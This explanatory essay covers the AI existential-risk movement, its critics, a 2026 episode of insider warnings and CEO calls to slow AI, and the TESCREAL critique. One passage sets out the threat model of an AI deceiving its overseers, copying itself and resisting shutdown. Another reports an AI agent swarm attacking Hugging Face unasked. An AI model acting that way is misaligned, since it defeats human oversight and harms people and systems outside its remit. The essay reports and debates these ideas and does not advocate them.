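# The existential-risk movement as an ideology: the critics' case, the charge of manufactured fear, and the replies

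## The movement, its critics and how the dispute reached the public

The existential-risk movement is a loose network of philosophers, donors, AI researchers and campaigners who treat reducing the risk of human extinction, above all from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), as a leading priority. It has no membership list or central leadership, and some of the people whom critics place in it would reject the description. Critics on both the left and the right hold that the movement is an ideology, and that its alarm serves AI companies, wealthy donors or people who want power over the industry. The dispute often mixes three questions: where the belief in an AI catastrophe came from, whom it serves, and whether it is true. Answering one doesn't settle the others, since a warning can be true or false regardless of who benefits from it.

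### The ideas and the people who hold them

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. On this definition, a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived it. Many people use the term only for extinction. The worry is fairly new. Émile Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, writes that for nearly all of Western history virtually everyone believed humanity was indestructible. Torres is a philosopher who has written a history of thinking about extinction and is one of the movement's harshest critics.

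Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It began around 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started a society whose members pledged a tenth of their income to effective charities. At first it focused mostly on global health, funding things like mosquito nets and deworming pills. Over the 2010s a growing share of its money and talent went to existential risk, in large part because even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would save many lives in expectation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives a simple version of this calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

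That sum includes only people now alive. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, also count everyone who might live later. There could be so many of them that even a tiny reduction in the risk would do more good than almost anything else a donor could fund. Critics object to this step more than to any other, but the worry about AI doesn't depend on it. Someone who gives future generations no weight can still think eight million expected lives are worth some effort, provided the risk is real and the effort would reduce it.

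EA's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another large donor until FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

The rationalists are the online and Bay Area community around the website LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. They are unrelated to the philosophical school called rationalism. They were discussing runaway AI years before most effective altruists took it up, and they like to state beliefs as numerical probabilities. The term "p(doom)", meaning the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe, comes from this habit.

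These groups overlap heavily, but worrying about AI doesn't make someone a member of any of them. Gowers agreed this year to advise a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because, he explains, he doesn't know how worried he ought to be; until recently climate change troubled him more. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned of serious risks for years, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he also criticised "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He thought some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. A criticism that applies to one part of the network may therefore not apply to another.

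The argument that advanced AI could escape human control starts with how the systems are made. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding the behaviour they want, rather than writing out its aims line by line, and they cannot yet check reliably what the training has instilled. Fortune (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, as saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs". Proponents argue that slightly wrong aims do little harm while a system is weak. But almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and less interference, so a capable enough system might deceive its overseers, copy itself elsewhere and resist attempts to shut it down. If AI also takes over the work of improving AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, its abilities could surpass its overseers' before they have time to react. Extinction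 would also require that such a system win a conflict with humanity and that people not survive its victory. Sceptics dispute every stage. They question whether training produces stable aims at all, whether self-improvement could go far before running into limits, and whether people would fail to notice and intervene.

Two research communities study what can go wrong with AI, and they have never got on well. AI safety grew out of concern about losing control of advanced systems, and drew many of its people and much of its early money from the groups above. AI ethics grew out of concern about present harms such as bias and surveillance. A typical AI ethics study is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned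 men. Researchers can measure such harm now and identify the people it affects, whereas the catastrophe that worries safety researchers has not happened and, if they are right, nobody could study it afterwards.

### From 2002 to the extinction statement

The main dates before the present dispute are these:

- 2000: Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
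- 2002: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes "Existential Risks", the paper that gives the concept its standard definition. Bostrom's list of possible causes already includes a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human.
- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The university closes it in 2024.
- 2009: Yudkowsky launches LessWrong, and Ord and MacAskill start their giving society.
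- 2012: Academics at Cambridge set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.
- 2014: The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others found the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and grant-making charity.
- January 2015: The institute publishes an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The letter, which Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk sign, does not ask anyone to slow down.
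- December 2015: Sam Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI. In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues leave it to found Anthropic. Both companies give safety as a founding purpose.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes a second letter, which asks all laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Tens of thousands of people sign. No leading laboratory pauses.
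- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, publishes a statement one sentence long.

That sentence called for the world to give "the risk of extinction from AI" the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers, investors and academics signed it, as did the heads of the leading AI companies, including Altman and Amodei. The two sides have argued over the company heads' signatures ever since. Defenders took them as an admission of danger from the people best placed to know, while critics took them as manufacturers advertising the power of their product.

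Insiders also gave warnings in the same years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four notable exits or mass statements between 2023 and the summer of 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, later a Nobel laureate, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI a year later with a post that drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable systems) signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

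### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had worked at the two companies for about three years, the last four months at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Calcalist quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are locked in a race.

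In a passage in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." If anything, he wrote, executives tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. He had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held OpenAI shares, according to an interview in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

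The thread had drawn over 110 million views within about a day. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so far fewer people must have read and weighed the argument. Even so, the thread's audience was roughly twenty times that of a very similar complaint Leike made in 2024.

Replies from current Anthropic employees made the story much bigger. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team (alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate of the chance was over 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Marks, posting in a personal capacity, added that more senior employees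 tend to be more concerned. Hubinger later clarified that he considered today's models low risk and was talking about future ones, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

Newspapers and broadcasters soon set Hubinger's number beside others. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Hinton's 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction and Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures are hard to compare because Amodei's phrase covers outcomes well short of extinction and only Hubinger's figure has a ten-year limit. All of them are personal judgements rather than the output of a model that someone else could rerun.

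The timing of Hubinger's post also raised suspicion. Anthropic was weeks away from an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Many people thought the post was either a public-relations blunder or calculated fear marketing. Politicians mostly took it as sincere. Within about 48 hours, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, was preparing a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

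On Saturday 12 September, the heads of the AI companies called for a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that at 10 a.m. Eastern time Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. An hour later Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes his AI laboratory, quoted it with the words "Dario is right". Musk had also signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. Altman agreed at 12:30, and in an interview released the same day he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's direction that evening.

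Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the danger.

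The essay's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress; and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The steps that would slow progress depend on other companies and governments, and Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training.

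Anthropic went public in November, pricing its shares at $83, above the expected range, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, the most in history. The shares opened 34% higher on 19 November. Public talk of extinction had plainly not frightened investors off, but the price alone can't show whether it attracted any.

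### The critics

AI ethics researchers and left-wing writers make up the oldest camp, and Timnit Gebru is its best-known figure. Gebru co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she lost the job after co-writing a paper on the dangers of large language models and refusing a demand to take her name off it. According to TIME, Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose research includes the AI industry's dependence on badly paid workers, many of them in the Global South. With Torres, she coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of ideologies that they see behind the race to build human-level AI. On 30 September 2026, three weeks after Coxon's post, she received a Right Livelihood Award, an international prize that a Stockholm foundation has given since 1980. The foundation honoured her "for challenging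 concentrated power in artificial intelligence" (Right Livelihood, *2026 Announcement*, 2026).

Journalists on the left made a related complaint that September. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) argues that it hardly matters what the executives believe, because their talk of extinction is convenient either way. She says it draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, and that it came just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines.

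Technology journalists and academics who see hype in the warnings form a looser group, and they disagree with one another about a good deal. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without evidence of any specific negligence, Fortune (2026) reported. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejected extinction by 2030 as fantasy. But he also defended Coxon against false stories about his career, and valued the thread as testimony about what people inside the two companies think. Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that a commercial race makes the risks worse. He objected that Amodei's company should not police the race because it was winning it and preparing to sell shares.

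On the right, the critics are mostly technology investors and people in or close to the Trump administration, which has campaigned against effective altruism. The most prominent is David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official. On the night of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that if they didn't, their call would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or psychological warfare timed for the midterm elections, which were then 51 days away. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes rules or regulators to suit itself. Sacks and others also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei had granted much of this in the essay, where he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead. In November he published a sequel,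 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken towards them without waiting for a law.

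## What it means to call the movement an ideology

In its neutral sense, "ideology" means any shared system of beliefs and values. The existential-risk movement and most of its opponents have an ideology in this sense, so the label alone is not a criticism. The movement's critics usually use the word in a second sense, for a set of beliefs that is defective because of its origin, its resistance to evidence or the power it serves. They therefore have to show that the movement's beliefs are defective in one of these ways.

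The French writer Antoine Destutt de Tracy coined the word "ideology" around 1800 for a science of ideas, which he hoped would teach people to notice when they believed something because they wanted to. Napoleon turned it into an insult for reformers who wanted to replace tradition with a rational system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) traces several later traditions. Conservatives have stayed close to Napoleon's complaint about abstract doctrine in politics, while many Marxists have used the word for ideas that hide or excuse domination. Both uses appear in the argument about AI. Left-wing critics who ask whom the extinction warnings serve are close to the Marxist use, while a right-wing critic who distrusts effective altruists for basing policy on expected-value calculations is closer to Napoleon's.

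### Three kinds of defect

The philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three ways to criticise an ideology, which Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, summarise:

- **Genetic:** once people understand how the beliefs arose and spread, they have reason to reject them. The claim that fear of AI descends from eugenics is a criticism of this kind.
- **Epistemic:** people form, spread or accept the beliefs in faulty ways. An example is the claim that no outcome could change a believer's mind.
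- **Functional:** the beliefs do harm when people accept them, chiefly by supporting an unjust order. An example is the claim that talk of extinction shields AI companies from scrutiny.

Functional critics often add that the beliefs exist because they do this harm. This stronger claim needs a mechanism, since an effect can't bring about its own cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for two kinds of mechanism. People might spread a belief on purpose for its effects, or some process of selection might favour it without anyone intending it, as when donors keep funding those who hold it until other views fade. Showing that AI companies benefited from a warning isn't enough to show that the benefit explains the warning.

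Haslanger (2017) explains in *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements* that Tommie Shelby, a philosopher who writes mainly about racism, defines an ideology as a widely held set of beliefs and implicit judgements that misrepresents important social realities and, through that distortion, creates or maintains unjust relations. Both conditions have to hold, so anyone who applies this definition to the warnings about AI must show that they misrepresent the danger before calling them an ideology. Calling them an ideology therefore can't be used as an argument that they misrepresent it.

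Haslanger agrees that ideologies sustain injustice but thinks Shelby puts too much weight on shared beliefs. If a ruling elite organises a society around its own creed, the masses may act out that creed every day while believing something else, or several different things. Haslanger therefore argues that ideology also includes culture and practice, including the habits that determine what people notice and the tools they reason with. On this account, a successful ideology isn't always false, because it can help create the facts that seem to support it.

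A critic who followed Haslanger would focus less on the claim that AI might kill everyone than on the routines around it, such as trading p(doom) figures, ranking causes by expected lives saved, and offering young researchers grants to work on one problem rather than another. Those routines might support an unjust arrangement even if the danger were real, so proving that they do would not establish how large the danger is.

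### Five claims inside one charge

When critics call the movement an ideology they are usually making several of the following claims at once. Each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Origins:** the belief comes from a discredited or irrelevant source | Texts and careers showing that today's arguments still depend on that source | People with no link to the source who reach the same view by another route |
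| **Handling of evidence:** believers protect the view from unwelcome facts | Failed forecasts that changed nobody's mind; doubters who lost jobs or grants | Forecasts with dates attached, and estimates that have fallen as well as risen |
| **Interests:** the alarm benefits companies, donors or would-be regulators | Money, rules or influence that people gained through the warnings | Warnings that cost the speakers more than they gained |
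| **Sincerity:** the speakers don't believe what they say | Private messages or decisions at odds with their public statements | Private statements at least as alarmed as the public ones |
| **Effects:** the warnings mislead the public or crowd out other problems | Polls, news coverage and budgets that shifted because of the warnings | Fear that was there before the warnings, or attention to other harms that grew alongside them |

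Under Geuss's three headings, the claim about origins is genetic, the claim about evidence is epistemic, and the claims about interests and effects are functional. Insincerity doesn't fit well under any of them. Friedrich Engels thought that ideologists act with a "false consciousness", unaware of what really produces their ideas. An executive who talks about extinction purely to sell shares knows why he is doing it. He may be a fraud, but he isn't driven by an ideology, or at least not by that one. Critics sometimes describe the same people as both cynics and fanatics, but they have to choose one description for any single statement.

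The risk could be large even if all five claims are true. People who handle evidence badly are sometimes right by luck. A firm that sells flood barriers profits from flood warnings, but its profit doesn't change the chance of a flood. A speaker can repeat a true warning without believing it, and a true warning can cause panic or distract people from something else.

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose her seat. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the position had lost her campaign donations instead, people might admire her courage, but that wouldn't make it right either. Similarly, when defenders of the movement cite the Anthropic shares that Jacob Coxon gave up by resigning, they don't show that his views are right.

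The five claims can still matter a good deal, because most people cannot assess alignment research themselves. Those who worry about AI do so largely because informed people say they are worried. Proof that those informed people were lying, or would lose their jobs if they said anything else, would remove much of that reason. That would leave only the technical arguments, which might support a high risk or a low one.

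### When an origin counts against a belief

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim false only because of where it came from. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan writes in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* that Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel named it in 1934. In the same period, Hans Reichenbach insisted that how someone discovers a theory and whether the theory is justified are separate questions. Srinivasan reports that he was probably answering the Nazis, who condemned theories, including his, because Jews had devised them.

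*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) gives a less grave example. Someone has suggested that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had an agonising skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the diagnosis is correct, anyone who wants to reject Marx's theory still has to find a flaw in his reasons.

Origins do matter in some cases, though. Klement shows that we can infer that a belief is probably true when a reliable process produced it. For example, if someone saw the cat on the mat from a few feet away in daylight, it is probably there. We can likewise infer that a belief is probably false when it came from a process that is wrong more often than right, but such processes are rare. Most unreliable processes, like wishful thinking or asking a Magic 8 Ball, are haphazard. Learning that a belief came from one of them may show that it is unjustified, but not that it is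 false.

A critic who wants to get from the movement's history to a conclusion about its beliefs therefore needs a debunking argument. This is an argument that a belief lacks justification because its cause would have produced it whatever the facts were. Applied to AI, it might go like this:

1. Members of the movement believe that AI poses a serious risk of extinction because of some cause C, such as a longing for a grand purpose or the pull of a close social circle.
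2. C would have produced the belief even if the risk were negligible.
3. The believers have no independent evidence or argument that is good enough to support the belief.
4. A belief with such a cause and no independent support is unjustified.
5. Therefore their belief is unjustified.

The fourth premise is the most plausible. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* describes how debunkers apply the reasoning behind it to ethics. They argue that if evolution shaped our moral beliefs without regard to moral truth, any match between the two would be a coincidence, and that people who learn this are no longer justified in holding those beliefs.

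The other premises are harder to establish. On the first, Klement points out that most beliefs have causes that even the people who hold them can't see, so we usually have to guess at the best explanation. We also have no reason to expect one explanation for a whole network. Geoffrey Hinton and a student who found LessWrong at sixteen may have come to worry about AI for quite different reasons. The second premise depends on how believers would have reacted to different facts. Dario Amodei changed his mind about slowing down after new events, which counts a little against this premise, although he mainly changed his view of the remedy.

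The third premise is the hardest to defend. Proponents have an argument that starts from how developers train AI systems, and it should be judged on its merits. To establish the premise, a critic has to find the fault in that argument, and after that the story about origins adds little.

Even a successful debunking argument does not show that the risk is small. To show that, a critic could add that human extinction would be so extraordinary that people should think it very unlikely until they have good reasons not to. Many sceptics find this a reasonable starting point, but it does not depend on the movement's history.

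Srinivasan doubts that debunking arguments of this kind can succeed. Suppose a critic tells a feminist that she holds her views only because of a left-wing education, and she replies that she holds them because she has reflected on women's experience. We need a view on whether feminist beliefs are justified before we can decide which of them has described her method correctly. The AI dispute has the same structure. A researcher explains that she worries because of how training works, and a critic answers that she learned to find that persuasive in the Bay Area.

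The charge of ideology can also be turned on the people who make it. Émile Torres left an evangelical faith and then embraced transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of body and mind through technology. Transhumanism filled what Torres has called "a religion-shaped hole", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026). A hostile biographer could explain Torres's present views as those of a disillusioned convert, but that would no more answer Torres's arguments than a similar explanation answers the movement's. Buchanan and Levinson raise the same difficulty for all critics of ideology: if anyone's thinking can be distorted, critics need some reason to believe that theirs has not been.

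Srinivasan finds more promise in histories that show what a set of ideas does in the world, whether or not the ideas are true. One of her examples is the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that human rights became the dominant moral language partly because it let powerful states justify intervening abroad while inequality grew. Even if Moyn is right, torture is still wrong. A critic could similarly argue that extinction became the most prominent worry about AI because powerful people found it comfortable. The critic would then need evidence about how that worry became prominent, and could leave the question of whether the danger is real to engineers.

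### Four other movements

A workable definition of ideology has to account for movements that had founders, funders and shared values and were nevertheless right, such as the British campaign against slavery. Quakers and evangelical Anglicans led that campaign, largely out of religious conviction, and prosperous supporters helped pay for it. Buchanan and Levinson observe that "moral pioneers", the first people to challenge a practice that nearly everyone accepts, tend to be privileged. They can withstand losing friends and business, and others listen to them.

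A planter of the time could have described all this accurately and called it an ideology. On Shelby's definition he would have been wrong, since the abolitionists neither misrepresented slavery nor helped sustain an injustice. But nobody could have reached that verdict without first making up their mind about slavery. The comparison is too favorable to the AI movement in one respect, because abolitionists were condemning a cruelty that already existed, whereas the warning about AI is a forecast.

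The climate movement is a closer match because it too warns about the future. Rich foundations support it, some firms would profit from its success, and activists find a purpose in it. A debunking argument against it fails at the third premise, since people with no stake in the movement can measure the warming. This shows that having rich funders and committed activists doesn't discredit a warning. But the evidence climate scientists have doesn't support the AI warning. Experiments on current models bear on some steps of the argument for extinction risk, but researchers have no series of past AI catastrophes to extrapolate from.

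The AI ethics community would also fail a test based only on origins and interests. It has well-known founders and strong shared values, large American foundations provided the initial funding for Timnit Gebru's institute, and its researchers gain standing when people see present harms as the main problem with AI. These facts don't affect the error rates in *Gender Shades*, which any competent sceptic could check by running the programs again. The community's further claim, that worry about extinction is a distraction, can't be checked that way and needs its own evidence.

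Critics find more to object to in techno-optimism, the belief that technology left largely alone will solve most human problems. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) calls the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" an example of free-market fundamentalism that treats democratic government as an obstacle. An essay on Techdirt objects to the related habit of presenting technological progress as destiny and dismissing critics as "decels" (decelerationists). It compares this to the Marxist belief that revolution was inevitable.

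These criticisms are partly epistemic and would be serious if accurate, because people who regard doubt as a kind of treason will miss their own mistakes. Andreessen's firm has a more direct financial interest in light regulation than most philosophers have in strict regulation, but technology may still have done all the good he credits it with. Anyone who thinks his investments refute him would have to accept the same argument about Dustin Moskovitz's donations.

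### The comparison with religion

According to Religion News Service, Torres calls the TESCREAL bundle a "secular religion" large enough to contain a "clash of eschatologies", or doctrines about the end of the world. Some believers expect AI to bring paradise, while others expect it to bring doom. Many people placed in the bundle think the category is too broad or too slanted to be useful. Others besides Torres have made comparisons to religion. Amodei complained of "quasi-religious" thinking about AI risk, and Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* quotes Sam Altman's remark that the most successful founders set out to create "something closer to a religion".

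One version of the comparison is about plot. The Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse* divides apocalyptic stories into stages: a prophecy, a period of trials, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, and an intervention that saves or judges the world. Hans Moravec's and Ray Kurzweil's early, hopeful books about intelligent machines fit this pattern well, with upheaval followed by a new Eden. But *The AI Apocalypse* also gives an approaching asteroid as an example of the moment of peril. If astronomers found a real asteroid on course for Earth, their announcement and the mission to deflect it would fit the stages just as well. True and false warnings of catastrophe have much the same plot, so we can't use the plot to tell them apart.

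Another version of the comparison to religion concerns what believers get from the movement, such as meaning, fellowship and hope. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* replies that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing very sinister about it. The reply seems right about this version, because if a shared wish to do good made a religion, most charities and political parties would be religions too. But it doesn't answer critics who mean that the movement has sacred authorities or punishes heresy. Those are claims about how its members handle evidence, and critics can make and test them without mentioning religion.

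The comparison is most useful when the subject is law. Canopy Forum starts from the principle of public reason, which holds that laws in a society with many faiths should rest on reasons that people outside any one faith can accept. Arguments about AI regulation would fail that standard if they secretly depended on a creed. Some of the movement's arguments are more open to this objection than others. A legislator with no interest in philosophy can ask whether companies are able to control their systems and call witnesses on both sides, but would find it much harder to judge a case for regulation that depended on the value of trillions of possible future people.

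### Opposed accounts of motive

Critics also disagree about the purpose of the alarm. Some think it is meant to attract money. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Longtermism and AI* (2023) repeats the complaint that Altman and Elon Musk, who both signed warnings about extinction, stand to gain by suggesting that only their products can save us. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises and dangers too distant to check keep investors interested for years. In this account, existential risk lets investors present an extreme gamble as a moral duty, and the whole programme treats regulation as obsolete. Some critics on the right believe nearly the reverse, that the alarm is meant to restrict the industry, or at least to put it under the control of people who dislike it.

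Both accounts can be true of different people. A chief executive preparing to sell shares and a campaigner who wants to ban superintelligence may sign the same statement for opposite reasons, and readers can't tell their motives from the list of signatures. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is a separate claim, but it's compatible with the investment story, because a company could hope both to impress investors and to win rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Critics can't coherently claim that one united movement is trying both to inflate the industry and to shut it down. Belsunces Gonçalves places longtermism within the same broad family as Andreessen's free-market politics, yet Andreessen lists "existential risk" in his manifesto among the ideas he opposes.

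The disagreement doesn't refute either group of critics, but it shows how easily people can find a selfish motive for anything. They can accuse a company of trying to capture the regulator if it asks for regulation, and of greed if it opposes regulation. They can also say that a company is advertising when it warns of extinction, and hiding the danger when it keeps quiet. Nothing could count against an explanation that fits every behaviour, which is the same fault that critics find in the movement's beliefs.

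When Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, he named something they could do that would count against his view. A refusal would be less informative, because a company that wanted only favourable rules would refuse, but so would a company that was frightened of AI and expected a more reckless rival to take its place.

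## The TESCREAL argument: eugenics, utopia and the origins of the movement

The best-known attempt to trace the movement to a discredited source is "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. It was published in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that could do any intellectual work a person can do. They argue that the values behind this goal come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid answering for the harm they do now. If they are right, the people who warn about AI and the people who sell it got their values from the same source.

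### Seven ideologies in one acronym

Gebru had suggested a paper about the influence of eugenic thinking on AGI, and the acronym began as a way to shorten it. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 conversation between the two, they recall that the draft kept getting stuck on biography. Nick Bostrom alone was a transhumanist who had joined the Extropians, expected a technological singularity, knew the leading cosmist well, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. Repeating this sort of thing for every person made it "kind of impossible to get to the point", Gebru says. Torres proposed taking the first letters of the seven ideologies, in roughly the order they appeared. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated retelling of the paper, describes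 them along these lines:

- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957.
- Extropianism is a libertarian kind of transhumanism that looks forward to limitless growth in intelligence and lifespan. Max More and Tom Morrow founded its institute in 1988.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that self-improving AI will soon change the world faster than anyone can follow. Ray Kurzweil expects this in 2045.
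- Cosmism, in its modern form, holds that our descendants, many of them minds running on computers, should spread into space and re-engineer the universe. Ben Goertzel published its manifesto in 2010.
- Rationalism (the LessWrong community's project of training people to reason better), effective altruism and longtermism complete the list.

Torres had already explained the acronym to the public in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. That article defines a "TESCREAList" twice, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of its ideologies. The second definition covers far more people, and under it the claim that the ideologies overlap is partly true by definition. Marc Andreessen put the word in his Twitter profile, but few others have accepted the label.

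### The argument in outline

Gebru and Torres make five main claims:

1. The seven ideologies share people, institutions and money, so it makes sense to treat them as one bundle.
2. The bundle descends from twentieth-century eugenics by way of transhumanism, and it keeps many of the old attitudes.
3. Its ideals drive the race to AGI.
4. People who fear AGI and people who want it sooner belong to the same tradition.
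5. Nobody can test a system for safety if it has no defined purpose.

They conclude that researchers should stop pursuing AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, for which they can write safety protocols. The historical claims are meant to explain why people want to build AGI, and only the claim about testing bears directly on whether it would be safe.

### Shared people, institutions and money

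Much of the evidence for treating TESCREAL as a single bundle concerns careers and investments. Jaan Tallinn co-founded two of the movement's main institutions, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, and was an early investor in DeepMind. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and Demis Hassabis secured Thiel's money for DeepMind after the 2010 Singularity Summit. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, mostly from people whom Gebru and Torres connect to the bundle, including Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose companies put in $500 million.

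These links are real, and some are awkward for the movement. Tallinn has helped fund both warnings about AI and two of the companies building it. His shareholdings alone don't show whether he wanted a return or a say in how the companies behave, but either way his money helped them grow. Other links are weaker than they look. Globaia lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy as money for Elon Musk's company xAI, but the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advised xAI.

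James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in June 2023 in the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". Hughes is a sociologist who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which favours technological progress from the political left. He and Sennesh argued that critics were imagining a toxic bundle of philosophies promoted by a cabal of Silicon Valley elites, and that these philosophies contradict one another. They called the label "an excuse for lazy scholarship and bad arguments". They were still disputing it in 2025 in *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, an episode of the podcast Bungacast that also covered possible alternatives to "bourgeois futurism".

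The word "conspiracy" seems unfair, because conspiracy theories usually posit secret coordination, whereas Gebru and Torres rely on published manifestos, reported investments and public grants. The complaint that the philosophies contradict each other is better. Extropians wanted free markets to steer the future, and a left-wing futurist like Hughes does not. Two groups can also each overlap with a third without being connected to each other. A donor who buys mosquito nets may know some rationalists, and the rationalists may know some Extropians, but it doesn't follow that the donor has a view on uploading minds. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong complained on a podcast in 2024, "I've never in my life met a cosmist".

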